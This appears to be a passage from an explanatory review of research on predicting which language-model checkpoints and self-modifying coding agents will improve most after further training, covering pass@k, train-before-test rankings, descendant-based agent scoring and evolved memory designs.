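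So a checkpoint can be a bad starting point for one kind of fine-tuning and a good one for another. The harm from long pretraining is well supported for small models, but Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. These experiments don't show how much it affects today's largest models.

### Fine-tuning scores and reinforcement learning

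The same problem can arise between the two stages of post-training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights, then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They tested the models on seven mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama models, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

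Some ways of raising the score after fine-tuning lowered the score after reinforcement learning. Training on the same examples eight times instead of twice had this effect. Training on only the shortest examples also raised the fine-tuning score quickly, but those models gained less from reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@64 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem 30% of the time:

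| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half | 50% | 50% |
| Sometimes solves all | 30% | almost 100% |

The second model has more to gain from reinforcement learning because it will earn a reward on every problem at least some of the time, while the first never earns one on half of them. The first model is like an agent in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation with a wrong gene that guessing cannot fix.

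The other predictor was the model's error on fine-tuning examples it hadn't trained on. This error rises when a model memorises its training examples, even while its test score is still improving. The table shows how well each measure predicted the models' ranking after reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What varied between models | Model | Pass@1 | Error on unseen examples | Pass@64 |
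|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was therefore a useful guide, but less useful than pass@64. These results cover only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Kang and colleagues also left their Qwen models out of this comparison because those models all finished with similar scores regardless of their fine-tuning.

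Later results on pass@k, the general form of this measure, are mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods on a small Qwen model. The method with the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst result after it, and ranking the methods by pass@k didn't always match their final order either. Both findings could be right, since a measure can separate strong models from weak ones without reliably ranking models of similar strength.

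Developers can now choose from several such measures. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists error on unseen examples, pass@k and the diversity of a model's answers as signs of how well it will respond to reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also recommends judging a checkpoint by its potential after post-training, not just its current accuracy.

### Predicting which base models will make good coding agents

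For coding agents, an early score may contain almost no information. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs, which takes many steps and requires tools. Most base models can't use the tools reliably, so they score close to zero however much they know about programming, much as on Hinton and Nowlan's flat landscape.

Simpler tests give base models higher scores but can be poor predictors of how the models will rank after post-training. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) compared ten base models with their developers' post-trained versions. The base models' scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.09 for MBPP, a similar test, and 0.83 for RepoBench, a test of completing code using other files in the same project.

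Yu and colleagues designed a test that gives base models partial credit. They replayed successful runs by trained agents and checked the software after every change to find the first one that fixed the fault. They then showed each base model everything up to that point and measured its response in three ways:

- how much probability it gave to the successful action
- whether it could pick that action out from three that failed
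- whether it could produce a working action of its own in up to 32 attempts

With runs from a separate set of coding tasks, the three measures had rank correlations of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 with the final scores.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Yu and colleagues compared different versions of their measures on the same ten models. Each developer had also used its own post-training method, so the final scores didn't depend only on the base models. To check this, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning. The models then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. This order matched their published scores and, with one set of runs, the predictions of all three measures. With other sets of runs, some measures agreed less well. Three models are too few to show how accurate the predictions would be in general.

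### Giving every model the same training before testing

Developers can also compare models' potential by giving them all the same training before testing them. This corrects for a problem in ordinary comparisons, where some models have practised for the test more than others. Suppose one model scores 70 because its training included many similar questions, while another scores 60 without that practice. If both then train on the same questions and score 72 and 80, the first model's earlier lead came from its preparation.

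Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training on the test task affects many published comparisons of models. A developer can do this without cheating, by training on questions of the same kind but not on the test's own questions. When the researchers gave older and newer models the same relevant training, performance depended on scale in the same way for both groups. Many abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models no longer appeared suddenly.

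Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this approach to 61 models and 24 tests. They fine-tuned every model separately for each test, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then checked whether different tests ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

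| Test or group of tests | Average tau without equal training | Average tau with equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of tests | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |

If we ignore ties, the first row means that two tests agreed on about 76% of model pairs before equal training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

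This is strong evidence that unequal preparation distorts rankings, but it doesn't show that equal training would help as much when a developer chooses between similar models. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so much of the agreement may come from every test ranking large models above small ones. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six tests where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve.

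Even when all models get equal training, training on material close to a test can raise their scores by teaching them the format or common types of question, without making them more capable in general. If some models learn these more easily than others, the ranking could reflect that instead of general ability.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Before the extra fine-tuning, they ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from 2025. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the rankings on the 24 tests after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The later rankings therefore seem to reflect something already present in the base models. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also made rankings more consistent, with reinforcement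 learning that needed no separate training data, so the effect doesn't depend on one kind of preparation.

The evidence therefore supports equal training more as a way to rank models than as a measure of their general ability. A developer can reduce the risk by also testing the fine-tuned models on held-out tasks. Equal training takes more computation than ordinary testing, and it isn't possible when a test has no training data or a company doesn't let outsiders fine-tune its model.

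Equal training may also give developers better incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a competition between developers who can train their models for a test. It proves that current tests have no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own. With equal training before the test, and under mild conditions, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

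### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Some AI agents modify themselves, which brings the choice closer to evolution. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent produces new agents by changing its own program but not the language model it uses. The system keeps an archive of agents, tests each new one on programming tasks, and uses the results to help choose which agents to modify next. Each new agent inherits its parent's changes, as in Lamarckian evolution.

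Always modifying the best agent so far can be a mistake, because an agent with a lower score may have made a change that allows its descendants to improve further. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) cites published results in which the full version of the system reached 50% on SWE-bench, while a greedy version, which favoured the current best agents, reached 39.7%.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tried to identify such agents by scoring whole family lines. They pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants, and divide the number of passed tests by the total. For example:

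| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Score for the family line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 30, or 60% |

A itself has the better score, but B's line looks more promising. The program draws a plausible success rate for each line at random, with more spread when there are fewer results, and modifies the agent whose line has the highest draw. The line with the highest percentage therefore doesn't always win, and lines with little evidence still get a chance. The program decides separately whether to create a new agent or run another test on an existing one.

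Wang and colleagues compared this system with two earlier ones, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. All three had a budget of 800 tests and started with the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The correlations show how well each system's scores predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. To avoid giving their own method an unfair advantage, they calculated its scores without the branch that contained the best descendant.

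| System | Correlation, weighted by number of tests | Unweighted correlation | Best final agent | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50.0% | did not finish |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 56.7% | 517 |

The results favour scoring by descendants, but the margin is small. With 60 tasks, the best two final agents were only two tasks apart, and the unweighted correlations were fairly close. On Polyglot, another set of programming problems, the new system again came first, with 30.5% against 27.1% and 25.4%, and its advantage in unweighted correlation was much larger. The saving in processor hours came at least partly from running many tests and modifications at once, so it isn't all due to the new score.

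In a longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the system improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may overfit to such a test, so they also tried the final agent on tasks from SWE-bench Lite that it hadn't seen during selection. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the original agent. This gain was smaller than on the selection tasks, but much of it carried over. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same language model, or about one task fewer than the final agent.

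A score based on descendants also takes time to become useful, because a new agent has no descendants and the program can use only the agent's own results. Stopping the search early could favour lines that improve quickly and then level off, a problem similar to short-horizon bias.

### Evolving how an agent learns from experience

In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also change the procedure they use to improve themselves. In the experiments, they added ways to measure their performance, diagnose failures and keep knowledge from one generation to the next. Such changes can therefore appear without specific instructions, but a description of the code doesn't show how much each change helped.

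Other researchers evolve an agent's memory directly. An agent can learn without changing its language model by storing notes about past tasks and using them later. Its memory design is the program that controls which notes it stores and when it retrieves them. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) uses another AI agent to write these programs. That agent reads earlier designs and records of how they performed, writes a new design, tests it in a working agent, and adds the results to an archive. The paper reports that the evolved designs were better at helping agents learn continually.

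*MemEvolve* (2025) also separates learning from evolution. An agent gathers experience in the inner loop, and the program changes the memory design in the outer loop to make later learning faster.

A score at birth would be almost useless for choosing between memory designs, so they have to be scored after the agents have gained experience. With no notes to retrieve, agents with a good design and agents with a bad one should perform about equally, just as agents with different learning rates did before learning in the coin-toss example.

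Whether each new design inherits its parent's notes also matters. If it starts with an empty memory, the process is Baldwinian, and a higher score suggests that the design itself is better. The process is partly Lamarckian if the design inherits the notes, and a higher score may then come from the notes. An experimenter could separate the effects of the design and the notes by giving each design an empty memory and the same series of tasks, then testing it on held-out tasks.
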